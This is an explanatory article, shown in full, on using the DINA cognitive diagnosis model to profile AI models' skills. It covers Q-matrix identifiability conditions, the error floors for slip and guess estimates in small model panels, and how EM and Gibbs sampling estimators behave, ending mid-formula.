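# Profiling AI Models' Skills with the DINA Cognitive Diagnosis Model: How Unstable Slip and Guess Estimates Are in Small Evaluations

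## The DINA model and the data an AI evaluation supplies

The DINA model is a statistical model from educational measurement that uses a test-taker's right and wrong answers to infer which of several skills they have mastered. It belongs to a family called cognitive diagnosis models, or diagnostic classification models. Psychometricians designed them for teachers, who need to know which skills a pupil lacks, and not only how the pupil ranks by total score, to decide what to teach next. Researchers have recently begun using them to assess AI models.

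A benchmark usually gives each AI model a single score, the share of questions it got right. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two language models that score 0.63 and 0.65 on a mathematics benchmark but may still differ widely in algebra and geometry. A developer who sees only the two scores doesn't know which skills further training should target. A safety evaluator has a similar problem when a dangerous task needs several skills at once, because an AI model that lacks one of them is closer to succeeding than an AI model that lacks them all.

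Some AI models have uneven skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a single capability number, cites an analysis by Burnham in which two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was roughly general capability. The other captured strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models. The single number still predicted benchmark scores well, so a skill profile is worth using only if it adds information beyond that number.

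Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that even an average score rests on a theory of capability, because it treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, lets questions differ in difficulty and, in its usual one-dimensional form, ranks test-takers on a continuous scale of ability. Cognitive diagnosis instead groups test-takers by what they can and cannot do.

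### Skills, items and the Q-matrix

A respondent is whoever answers the test, here an AI model, and N is the number of respondents. The panel is the set of AI models whose answers are used in the statistical fit. An item is one question or task scored right or wrong, and J is the number of items. A skill, also called an "attribute" in psychometrics, is an ability that a respondent either has or has not mastered, and K is the number of skills.

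The link between items and skills is the Q-matrix, a table with one row per item and one column per skill. It has a 1 where the item requires the skill and a 0 where it does not. Here is a small one:

| Item | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Solve 3x + 5 = 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Two angles of a triangle are 50° and 60°; find the third | 0 | 1 |
| 3. A rectangle has a perimeter of 26 cm and one side 3 cm longer than the other; find its area | 1 | 1 |

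In *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix*, Liu, Xu and Ying (2013) use the same pattern with addition and multiplication, and their third item is (2 + 3) × 2.

A skill profile lists the skills a respondent has and has not mastered. K skills allow 2^K profiles. If the skills are algebra and geometry, for example, the four profiles are neither, algebra only, geometry only, and both.

Subject experts normally fill in the Q-matrix by hand, which is slow for large benchmarks. Arda and colleagues instead had a language model list the skills each question needs, then merged similar descriptions into 100 skills. Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 of the resulting skill-question pairings. By majority vote they accepted 83.6%, which is decent for an automatic method but means they rejected about one in six.

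### From profile to answer

DINA gets from a profile to an answer in two steps. The first is the ideal response, written η (eta), which is 1 if respondent i has every skill that item j requires and 0 otherwise:

```
η_ij = α_i1^q_j1 × α_i2^q_j2 × ... × α_iK^q_jK
```

Here α_ik is 1 if respondent i has mastered skill k and 0 otherwise, and q_jk is the Q-matrix entry for item j and skill k. A skill that the item does not require has exponent 0, so its factor is 1 whether or not the respondent has mastered it. A required skill has a factor of 1 if the respondent has mastered it and 0 if not, so missing any required skill makes the whole product 0, regardless of the respondent's other skills. For a respondent who has mastered only algebra, the product is 1^1 × 0^0 = 1 on item 1 and 1^1 × 0^1 = 0 on item 3.

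The second step adds error. The slip rate s_j is the probability that a respondent with every required skill still fails item j. The guess rate g_j is the probability that a respondent who lacks at least one required skill passes it anyway. The chance of a correct answer is then

```
P(X_ij = 1) = (1 − s_j)^η_ij × g_j^(1 − η_ij)
```

which is a compact way of writing 1 − s_j for masters of the item and g_j for everyone else. With s = 0.1 and g = 0.2 on all three items, the four profiles have these chances of success:

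| Profile | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Algebra only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Geometry only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The two middle rows have the same expected score and opposite skills, which is the developer's problem in miniature.

We can infer a profile from the answers by multiplying the chances along each row and comparing the products. Multiplying is valid because DINA assumes that answers to different items are independent once the profile is known. For an AI model that passes item 1 and fails the other two, the products are 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 for neither skill, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 for algebra only, 0.016 for geometry only and 0.009 for both. If all four profiles were equally common beforehand, "algebra only" has a probability of 79%. An AI model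 that passes only item 3 has the same total score of one, but its most probable profile is "neither skill", at 76%, so its one success looks like a guess.

DINA stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate." In electronics, an "and" gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. In DINA, the inputs are the respondent's skills, which combine without any randomness. Noise enters after the gate, as slips and guesses. A related model, NIDA, puts the noise before the gate, at each skill.

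Despite their names, the slip and guess parameters measure only how often unexpected answers occur, whatever the cause. Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, warned that real slipping and guessing may be the least important causes. Poor wording, a mistake in the Q-matrix or an unforeseen way of solving the item also affects the estimates. For example, if item 3 needs no geometry, AI models with algebra only would pass it 90% of the time. If the three profiles that the Q-matrix treats as non-masters are equally common, the apparent guess rate would then rise from 0.2 to 0.43, even though no model guesses more often.

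An item's discrimination is the gap between the pass rates of masters and non-masters, 1 − s − g, which is 0.7 in the example. At zero, both groups pass equally often and the item carries no information about skills. Below zero, mastering a skill would lower the chance of success, so users of DINA normally require 1 − s to exceed g. Discrimination varies a good deal between real items. De la Torre (2009) analysed a set of fraction problems in *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation*. Pupils with the three skills needed for 7 3/5 − 4/5 got it right 87% of the time and other pupils only 3%, a discrimination of 0.84. On 3 7/8 − 2, which according to the Q-matrix needs only the skill of separating whole numbers from fractions, the slip rate was 0.25 and the guess rate 0.30, a discrimination of 0.45.

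### Relatives and origins

DINA has only two parameters per item, however many skills the item requires, because it assumes that a respondent who lacks one required skill has the same chance of success as a respondent who lacks all of them. Its "or" counterpart, DINO, counts a respondent as a master if they have any one of the listed skills, which suits items that can be solved in several ways. *The Generalized DINA Model Framework* (de la Torre, 2011) presents G-DINA, which allows each combination of the required skills its own chance of success. The log-linear cognitive diagnosis model (LCDM) builds the log-odds of success from a contribution for each required skill and each combination of them, and it contains DINA and DINO as special cases. For an item with three skills, the full general models need eight parameters and DINA needs two, so someone with little data has a reason to start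 from DINA even if they don't fully believe its assumption.

Macready and Dayton published work on mastery related to the DINA model in 1977. Haertel (1989), in *Using Restricted Latent Class Models to Map the Skill Structure*, treated DINA as a restricted latent class model, in which each profile is a hidden group of respondents and the Q-matrix restricts how the groups' answers may differ. Junker and Sijtsma described the model under its present name in 2001. Their example was a test in which 417 children reasoned about lengths, sizes and weights, such as working out the relation between A and C from "A is shorter than B" and "B is shorter than C". A scale with a single ability fitted the answers well, but they argued that a child's place on it could not show a teacher whether that child could reason this way about weights. Similarly, even when a single scale fits AI models' scores well,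 a model's place on it does not show whether the model has a particular skill.

De la Torre's 2009 tutorial made the DINA model usable by providing a full estimation procedure and offering a program on request. Its fraction data covered 2,144 pupils, 15 items and five skills. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) have since fitted the model to language models in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*.

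### Counting the unknowns

The slip rates, guess rates and respondents' profiles are all unknown in advance. Fitting DINA to J items and K skills means estimating a slip rate and a guess rate for each item, plus the proportion of respondents with each of the 2^K profiles. The proportions sum to one, so only 2^K − 1 of them are free, and the model has 2J + 2^K − 1 parameters in total. With 20 items and four skills, there are 40 item parameters and 15 free proportions, or 55 parameters.

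Adding skills increases the number of unknowns much faster than adding items does. Doubling the items to 40 adds 40 unknowns, while doubling the skills to eight raises the number of proportions from 15 to 255. One remedy de la Torre describes is to assume that all the skills depend on one general ability, which replaces the 2^K − 1 proportions with K + 1 numbers (five instead of 15 here).

Thirty AI models that answer 20 items produce 600 answers for estimating 55 unknowns, but the information is spread unevenly. Only respondents with every skill an item requires provide information about its slip rate. If half the models have each skill, independently of the others, only about four of the 30 have all the skills for an item that requires three, and we can't be certain which four. As this scarcity would suggest, Oka and Okada (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification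 Models in Small Sample Contexts*, found that slip and guess estimates were poor in classroom-sized samples.

The data form a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. Each item has its own slip and guess rates, and the evidence about them is in that item's column, which holds the answers from every AI model in the panel. The guess rate, for instance, is the share of the item's non-masters that passed it. The evidence about an AI model's profile is in its own row. Adding another hundred AI models to the panel would improve the slip and guess estimates but would add no answers from the AI model that the evaluator cares about.

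How well an evaluation determines slip and guess is therefore a separate question from how well it classifies skills. In the three-item example, the skill profile can remain uncertain even when the slip rate of 0.1 and the guess rate of 0.2 are known exactly. Suppose an AI model passes items 1 and 2 but fails item 3. If all four profiles were equally likely beforehand, "algebra only" and "geometry only" now each have a probability of 36%, "both" has 20% and "neither" 8%. Passing a second algebra item would raise the probability that the AI model has mastered algebra from 56% to 85%.

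### Few models, few items, few items per skill

DINA needs the whole table of answers, and AI evaluators often don't keep it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) complains that evaluators routinely discard individual answers once they have computed the aggregate scores. Where the answers survive, the table is usually wide and short, with many items and few AI models. OpenEval, an archive that accompanies the paper, holds over 10.7 million answers to more than 160,000 items, but the number of AI models per dataset runs from 11 to 252. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a similar repository, and three of its datasets have these dimensions:

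| Dataset | Items | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 198 | 69 |
| JudgeBench (judging other models' answers) | 350 | 55 |
| Wordle Arena (word puzzles) | 63 | 46 |

These panels are tiny compared with the 2,144 pupils in the fraction data. A shortage of AI models makes the estimates of slip and guess, which come from the columns of the table, less stable. The shortage is also hard to fix, because an evaluator can write more questions but cannot create more AI models that differ in useful ways.

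When a suite has few items, each AI model's row contains little data. A suite of 20 tasks gives 20 right-or-wrong results for each model, whether the panel has 30 models or 3,000.

A shortage of items per skill is easier to overlook, because even a very large benchmark can have one. Arda and colleagues worked with 9,523 items and 3,811 language models, and their 100 skills averaged about 139 items each, but 36% of the skills had fewer than ten. Instead of DINA, they fitted a neural network that grades mastery between 0 and 1, but the thin coverage comes from the Q-matrix and would affect DINA too. The thousands of items on other skills are of little help with a skill that has only six.

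## Theory: what the answers can and cannot determine

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different probabilities for the data. In DINA the parameters are the slip rates, the guess rates and the share of respondents with each profile. Together they determine the probability of each of the 2^J possible rows of passes and fails. If two sets of parameters give every row the same probability, no number of respondents can show which set is right, because adding respondents only makes the estimates of those probabilities more precise.

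The problem arises even with one skill and one item. Suppose 55% of AI models pass the item. Half of the models could have the skill, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. Or 70% could have it, with a slip rate of 0.3 and the same guess rate. Both possibilities predict a 55% pass rate, and we have no other observation to tell us which is right.

Two items for the same skill give three independent numbers (the shares of AI models that pass both items, only item 1 and only item 2). That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are each item's slip and guess rates and the share of models that have the skill. With three items, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. Equal counts don't prove that a unique solution exists, but they suggest why the theory repeatedly requires three items per skill.

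### The Gu and Xu conditions

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out exactly which Q-matrices make DINA identifiable. They assume that the Q-matrix is correct, that every one of the 2^K profiles occurs in the population, and that masters of an item pass it more often than non-masters. All the slip rates, guess rates and profile shares are then identifiable if and only if the Q-matrix meets these conditions:

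- **Condition 1(i).** The Q-matrix is complete, meaning that for each skill some item requires that skill and no other. After reordering, its top K rows form an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The remaining J − K rows form a submatrix called Q*.
- **Condition 1(ii).** At least three items require each of the K skills.
- **Condition 2.** Any two different columns of Q* are distinct.

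Both Q-matrices below come from their paper and have six items and three skills. Each group of digits shows whether an item requires skills A, B and C.

| Item | Identifiable | Not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

The matrix on the right fails because the three columns of its lower half are identical, even though four items require each skill, compared with three in the matrix on the left. Items 4 to 6 all make the same comparison, between respondents who have every skill and everyone else.

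The conditions can be met with few items. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, calculate that a suite needs at least K + log₂ K + 1 items for K skills, with the logarithm rounded up. Twelve well-chosen items are enough for eight skills, whereas older general results on latent class models required 17. They also prove that the same three conditions are necessary and sufficient when the analyst must also learn the Q-matrix from the answers. An R routine documented as *din_identifiability function* takes a planned suite's Q-matrix and reports on each condition separately.

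### Equally good estimates at any sample size

Gu and Xu's 2017 paper includes a numerical demonstration, with two skills and ten items, of what happens when Condition 2 fails. Item 1 requires only one skill, item 2 requires only the other, and the other eight require both. In the earlier example, these would be one pure algebra question, one pure geometry question and eight that mix the two.

They set every slip and guess rate to 0.2, simulated 200 respondents and computed maximum likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. They then constructed a second set of estimates that fits exactly as well, and repeated this with 100,000 respondents.

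| | N = 200, first set | N = 200, second set | N = 100,000, first set | N = 100,000, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess rate, item 1 | 0.168 | 0.256 | 0.199 | 0.321 |
| Guess rate, item 2 | 0.201 | 0.107 | 0.201 | 0.046 |
| Log-likelihood | −1132.1264 | −1132.1264 | −571659.1708 | −571659.1708 |

Within each sample, the two solutions have the same log-likelihood, the measure of fit, to four decimal places. There are infinitely many other solutions between and around these two. Ordinary software run on the larger sample would return one solution, perhaps the one with guess rates of 0.32 and 0.05, and nothing in the fit would indicate that rates of 0.20 and 0.20 fit equally well.

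The reason is again that there are more unknowns than independent frequencies. The eight mixed items identify the respondents who have both skills, and their answers determine all the slip rates. All other respondents perform alike on the mixed items, whether they have algebra, geometry or neither. Only items 1 and 2 distinguish these three groups, and they supply three independent frequencies for four unknowns: the two guess rates and two of the groups' shares (the third share follows from the other two). Raising the guess rate of item 1 therefore does not worsen the fit if the guess rate of item 2 and the shares change to compensate.

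Both solutions still had the same slip rates for all ten items and the same guess rates for the eight mixed ones. Gu and Xu note that, in general, when only Condition 2 fails, the uncertainty is confined to the guess rates of the K single-skill items at the top of the matrix and to the profile shares. An evaluator could fix this suite by replacing two mixed questions, one with a second pure algebra question and the other with a second pure geometry question.

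### Skills with one or two items

If only one item requires a skill, nearly any true parameter values have alternatives that the answers cannot distinguish from them. *Blessing of dependence* (Gu, 2022) shows that, in suites where every item requires exactly one skill, two items per skill are enough to determine the parameters if each skill is statistically dependent on the others, but not if any skill is independent of the rest. Three items per skill are enough whether or not the skills are dependent.

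Dependence between the two skills makes up for the missing third algebra item. If AI models that are good at geometry tend to be good at algebra too, the geometry answers are weak evidence about algebra. If the skills are unrelated, the geometry answers contain no information about algebra, and five unknowns must still be estimated from three numbers.

Weak dependence between the skills helps estimation only a little. Gu and Xu (2018) simulated two skills with two items each, using 100 randomly chosen sets of true parameters and samples of up to 100,000. Errors generally shrank towards zero as the sample grew, but much more slowly when the two skills were close to independent.

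This helps somewhat with AI models, whose skills tend to rise together. But Liu and colleagues point out that if two skills always occur together, the answers cannot show whether an item requires one of them, the other or both. They also note that if every respondent has mastered every skill, the answers contain no information about the Q-matrix. A benchmark that every current AI model has saturated is close to that case. A panel therefore needs some weak models and some that are strong in some skills but weak in others.

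### Suites without single-skill items

Real tests fail the completeness condition more often than any other. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) compares two well-known datasets. A fraction-subtraction test with 20 items and eight skills has only three single-skill items, so at least five skills have none. The grammar section of an English proficiency examination, with 28 items and three skills, has at least three single-skill items for each skill, which satisfies all of Gu and Xu's conditions.

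Generating the Q-matrix with a language model does not solve this problem. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) had four language models produce 2,000 Q-matrices for 11 fraction problems and four skills. None of the 2,000 was complete, and neither was the experts' matrix. In the experts' matrix, every item that required simplifying, borrowing or separating whole numbers also required basic subtraction, so no item tested any of those three skills alone. Better labelling would not have helped much, because the items themselves combined the skills.

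Suites of agentic tasks seem likely to have the same weakness, since almost any task requires an AI model to follow instructions and use tools besides the skill being tested. The evaluator can drop the instruction-following column from the Q-matrix without losing anything if every AI model in the panel can follow instructions. Otherwise, the column has to stay, and the other skills have no single-skill items.

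Gu and Xu's theorem implies that an incomplete suite cannot identify the full set of parameters, but it may still identify some of them. *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* (Lin and Xu, 2026) gives an example with four skills and ten items, each of which requires exactly two skills. An AI model with only one skill qualifies for none of the items, just like a model with no skills, so five of the 16 profiles (no skills, and each skill alone) predict identical answers. We can't tell from the answers how common each of those five is. But if we merge them into one group, the group's total share is identifiable, and so are all the slip and guess rates.

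This result shows most clearly that estimation and classification are separate questions. In Lin and Xu's example, an evaluator with a large enough panel could estimate slip and guess as precisely as desired but still could not tell an AI model with one skill from an AI model with none.

Lin and Xu's guarantee requires that the items can be split into two blocks. No other Q-matrix may reproduce all the ideal response patterns in the first block. In the second, for any two skills, some item must require one but not the other, and another item must require the reverse. Across the whole test, each skill must be required by at least three items. Long tests often meet the condition on ideal patterns. In a sample of 1,000 random Q-matrices with 50 items, ten skills and about half the entries equal to 1, all met it, although none was complete. The designer of a short suite of multi-skill tasks can't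 assume the condition holds and would have to check.

### The error that remains

Gu and Xu proved that if a suite passes every check, the maximum likelihood estimates converge on the true values as the number of respondents grows. A panel of 30 AI models is far from that limit, and we can calculate the least error we should expect.

Imagine that we knew for certain which AI models had every skill that an item requires. We would estimate its slip rate as the share of those masters who failed it. The standard error of that share, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is

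```
SE(s) = sqrt( s(1 − s) / n )
```

where n is the number of masters. The formula for guess is the same with g in place of s and the number of non-masters in place of n. The table below applies both formulas to a panel of 30, with slip and guess rates of 0.1 and with half of the AI models mastering each skill independently of the others.

| Skills the item requires | Expected masters | SE of slip | Expected non-masters | SE of guess |
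|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.08 | 15 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.11 | 22.5 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.15 | 26.25 | 0.06 |

For the three-skill item, the standard error of the slip rate is larger than the slip rate itself, and even that slightly understates the uncertainty. With four masters of all three skills, the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the true rate is 0.1, there is a 66% chance that none of the four slips and the estimate is zero. About one panel in 50 would contain no master of all three skills, so its data could not be used to estimate the slip rate.

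The standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so precise estimates require many AI models. A standard error of 0.02 requires 0.09 / 0.0004 = 225 masters, which means about 450 AI models for the one-skill item and about 1,800 for the three-skill item, where one AI model in eight is a master. The largest panel in the OpenEval archive has 252 AI models.

Slip is usually harder to estimate than guess on multi-skill items because each extra required skill moves respondents from the masters to the non-masters. Estimating the three-skill item's slip rate precisely takes 1,800 AI models, compared with about 260 for its guess rate. This difference depends on the panel. If the skills are positively correlated, more AI models will have all three, up to 15 of the 30 if the skills always occur together. In a very strong panel, where 90% of the AI models have each skill, about 22 would be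 masters of the three-skill item and only eight would not, so the guess rate would be harder to estimate.

All these figures are lower bounds, because in practice the analyst doesn't know which models are masters and has to infer mastery from the same answers. In the three-item example, the AI model that failed only the combined item had a 20% probability of having both skills, so its failure counts as one fifth of a slip and four fifths of an expected failure by a non-master. Fractional counts like this give less information about the slip rate than counts from known masters. Treating the most probable profile as certain would bias the slip estimate. If one in ten of the supposed masters were really non-masters with a guess rate of 0.1, a true slip rate of 0.1 would look like 0.18.

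The real error can be much larger than the floor. Gu and Xu simulated the identifiable six-item matrix shown earlier, with all slip and guess rates at 0.2 and the eight profiles equally common. At N = 400, the mean squared error was 0.061 for slip and 0.041 for guess. If mastery were known, the squared errors of the six slip rates would add up to only about 0.007. So even if 0.061 is a total over all six items, the typical slip error was nearly three times the floor.

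### More items or more models

Adding items narrows that gap. A longer test makes it clearer which AI models are masters, so the uncertainty in the existing items' slip and guess estimates falls towards the floor. It can't fall below the floor, which depends on how many masters and non-masters answered the item, not on the length of the test. Each new item also has its own slip and guess rates to estimate from the same 30 AI models.

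Adding items can make up for having few models if we assume that many items share the same slip and guess rates. Lin and Xu also analyse a version of the model with one slip rate and one guess rate for the whole test. Under that assumption, 15 masters who answer 20 single-skill items supply 300 answers about one slip rate, and the floor falls from 0.08 to 0.017. The assumption is strong because it would hide differences like those between de la Torre's fraction items. It might be reasonable for items generated from one template, but much less so for a suite assembled from different benchmarks.

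Adding models cannot replace adding items, because each model still answers the same number of items. Consistency results for estimating profiles and item parameters together therefore assume that the numbers of models and items both grow.

An evaluator with 30 AI models and room for 20 tasks can satisfy all of Gu and Xu's conditions by including three single-skill tasks for each skill, whatever the remaining tasks require. When skills are scarce, these tasks also have the most masters, so their slip rates can be estimated most precisely. With four skills, they would take up 12 of the 20 places and leave eight for tasks that combine skills, whose slip rates can barely be estimated from 30 models.

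## How slip and guess are estimated, and where each estimator fails

If we knew which AI models had the skills an item requires (the item's "masters"), we could estimate its slip rate by counting the failures among them. Because we don't, the two standard methods, maximum likelihood and Bayesian sampling, repeat two steps. They use the current slip and guess rates to work out which AI models are probably masters, then use the probable masters to revise the rates. The two methods give almost the same answers with thousands of respondents, but with only four masters, maximum likelihood can put a slip rate at 0 when Bayesian sampling puts it at 0.17.

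### Maximum likelihood with the EM algorithm

Maximum likelihood is the usual choice. Sorrel, Escudero and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Approaches for Estimating Parameters in Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, cite a review that covered 13 applications of DINA, only one of which reported using anything else. The method maximises the probability of the whole table of answers:

```
L = Π_i Σ_l p_l × P(answers of respondent i | profile l)
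```

For each AI model i, the sum covers all 2^K profiles, weighting each by its share p_l of the population. Psychometricians call this *marginal* maximum likelihood because it averages over the profiles. Joint estimation, which treats each AI model's profile as another unknown, needs much larger tables.

No formula gives the maximum directly, so programs climb towards it with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

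1. Choose starting values for the slip rates, guess rates and profile shares.
2. For each AI model, compute the probability of every profile from its answers.
3. For each item, add up these probabilities to get the expected number of masters and the expected number of slips among them. Do the same for non-masters and their lucky passes.
4. Set the slip rate to expected slips divided by expected masters, and the guess rate to expected lucky passes divided by expected non-masters. Set each profile's share to its average probability across the panel.
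5. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimates or the likelihood barely change.

Here is one round of estimation for the three-item example. Ten AI models answer the algebra item, the geometry item and item 3, which needs both skills. The starting values are a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and equal shares for the four profiles. The masters of item 3 are the AI models with both skills.

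| Answers to items 1, 2 and 3 | AI models | Probability of both skills | Expected masters of item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, pass | 4 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| pass, pass, fail | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| pass, fail, pass | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| pass, fail, fail | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| fail, fail, fail | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected masters add up to 4.33, of which 0.42 come from AI models that failed the item, so the new slip rate is 0.42 / 4.33 = 0.097. That leaves 5.67 expected non-masters. About 1.09 of them passed, which makes the new guess rate 0.19. The share of AI models with both skills rises from 0.25 to 0.43. (Three items are too few to fit two skills in practice, but the arithmetic is the same for 20.)

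### How a slip rate gets stuck at zero

In *The Restricted DINA Model*, Nájera, Abad and colleagues (2023) identify step 4 as the weak point, where the program divides by the expected number of masters or non-masters. If that number is small, the estimate can easily be exactly 0 or 1, which psychometricians call a boundary estimate.

Small panels should produce many of these. Suppose half of a panel of 30 AI models have each skill, independently of the other skills. The suite has 12 single-skill tasks and eight tasks that need three skills each. If every true slip rate is 0.1, about eight of the 20 tasks will have masters but no slips. This calculation ignores any uncertainty about which models are masters.

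The EM loop can make this worse. In the three-item example, an AI model that fails only item 3 has a 20% probability of having both skills when the item's slip rate is 0.1. If the estimated slip rate drops to 0.01, that probability drops to 2.5%, so the failure adds much less to the expected slips and the estimate can drop again. If the estimate reaches exactly 0, no failure can count as a slip, and the estimate stays at 0 in every later round. A guess rate estimate of 0 also stays at 0, because every AI model that passes the item must then be a master, so no pass can count as a guess. Other items on the same skills reduce this risk by providing separate evidence of which AI models are masters, but they provide little evidence when each skill has only three or four items.

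Oka and Okada found slip estimates stuck at 0.0001, effectively zero, and connected this to a boundary problem that Philipp and colleagues (2018) and DeCarlo (2011) had described. They also found that items every respondent passed or every respondent failed caused maximum likelihood estimation to fail in as many as 29 of 100 simulated datasets. If everyone passes an item, the best-fitting values are a slip rate of 0 and a guess rate of 1, so the item has no discrimination.

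This should happen often with AI models, since benchmarks saturate. If 95% of current AI models pass an item, there is a 36% chance that all 20 models in a panel will pass it. Dropping the item solves the computational problem, but it leaves a skill that had three items with two, so the suite may no longer meet Gu and Xu's conditions.

### False confidence

A boundary estimate also distorts the skill profiles. Suppose an AI model passes ten algebra items and fails one whose estimated slip rate is 0. Its estimated probability of having mastered algebra is then zero despite the ten passes, because the failure multiplies the likelihood of its responses under mastery by zero. For a safety evaluation, this is a bad direction to err in, since the AI model would appear to lack a skill it has.

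When the estimated slip rate is 0, the formula for its standard error also gives 0, so the estimate looks perfectly certain. But four masters without a slip are weak evidence, because a true slip rate as high as 0.53 would still produce that result one time in 20. Kreitchmann, de la Torre and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving reliability estimation in cognitive diagnosis modeling* that boundary estimates can also cause numerical problems in computing the variance matrix from which software derives standard errors. Standard errors will be too small if the calculation treats the profile shares as known when the analyst estimated them from the same answers.

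Kreitchmann and colleagues measured how much confidence this creates. Programs normally estimate their own accuracy by averaging the probability of each respondent's assigned profile, treating the slip and guess estimates as if they were the true values. The table shows some of their DINA simulations with five skills and 15 items, where "whole-profile accuracy" is the share of respondents with every skill classified correctly.

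| True slip and guess rates | Respondents | True whole-profile accuracy | Accuracy according to EM | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

With 100 respondents and poor items, the program would report classifying 69% of respondents correctly when the real figure was 15%. To correct this, Kreitchmann and colleagues resample the respondents with replacement 500 times, refit the model to each resample, and average each respondent's profile probabilities over the fits. They found that 100 resamples were often enough. The correction works well with good items, but with poor ones the reported accuracy is still about twice the true accuracy.

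### Several peaks

EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, so it climbs to a peak near its starting point and stops, though there may be a higher peak elsewhere. Sorrel and colleagues explain that the R package GDINA therefore tries three sets of starting values by default and keeps the fit with the highest likelihood. Three sets are few for a suite where boundary estimates are common, since each such estimate can stop the algorithm at a different point. EM took less than a second in Sorrel and colleagues' tests, so an evaluator can easily try 100 starting points.

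Comparing the results from different starting points also helps diagnose the problem. If the likelihoods differ, there are several peaks, and the highest one found is the best candidate for the maximum likelihood estimate. If the likelihoods are the same but the slip or guess rates differ, the answers don't determine those rates, as with Gu and Xu's suite of two pure items and eight mixed ones. In that case the suite needs different items, because more computing will not help.

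### Bayesian estimation by Gibbs sampling

Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before anyone sees the answers. It updates the prior with the answers to produce a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. The convenient prior for slip and guess rates is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has a mean of a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning it gives every value in that range the same density.

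The posterior for a whole DINA model is too complicated to write down, but a method called Gibbs sampling can draw random values from it. Chung and Johnson (2018), in *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix in a Bayesian Framework*, set out the steps. When the Q-matrix is known, each round does the following:

1. Draw the profile shares at random, given how many AI models had each profile in the previous round.
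2. Draw one profile for each AI model, according to the probabilities that its answers imply.
3. Treat those profiles as correct, so that every AI model is definitely a master or a non-master of each item, and count slips and lucky passes.
4. Draw new slip and guess rates from these distributions:

```
s_j ~ Beta(1 + slips by masters,         1 + passes by masters)
g_j ~ Beta(1 + passes by non-masters,    1 + failures by non-masters)
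```

The ones come from the flat prior. After thousands of rounds, the analyst discards the early rounds, which depend on the starting values. The average of the remaining draws is the estimate, and their spread shows the uncertainty. If an AI model has a 20% chance of mastery, the Gibbs sampler counts it as a full master in about a fifth of the rounds, whereas EM would count it as one fifth of a master in every round. The spread of the sampler's slip rate draws therefore includes the uncertainty about which models are masters.

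Step 4 also requires that masters pass more often than non-masters (g < 1 − s), so the sampler draws g only from values below 1 − s and s only from values below 1 − g. Chung and Johnson note that Junker and Sijtsma had found violations of this rule in some fits that did not impose it.

Gibbs sampling takes longer than EM. Sorrel and colleagues ran two chains of 2,500 rounds and discarded the first 500, which took about a minute for 100 respondents and half an hour for 2,000.

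### Four masters and no slips

Suppose four AI models have all the skills an item requires and none of them slips. Maximum likelihood estimates the slip rate as 0 / 4 = 0. With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 5), which has a mean of 1/6, or about 0.17. This posterior is wide, with a 5% chance that the slip rate is above 0.45.

If the panel contains no masters, maximum likelihood cannot estimate the slip rate because it would have to divide by zero. The Gibbs sampler still produces a number. With no data on masters, the posterior equals the prior, whose mean is 0.5, or 0.4 if the guess rate is 0.2 and the slip rate must therefore stay below 0.8. A reader who sees only "slip rate: 0.4" in a results table might mistake it for a measurement.

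The flat prior is equivalent to adding two imaginary masters to the panel, one of whom slips. If n real masters have a true slip rate of s, the posterior mean will on average be

```
(1 + n·s) / (n + 2)
```

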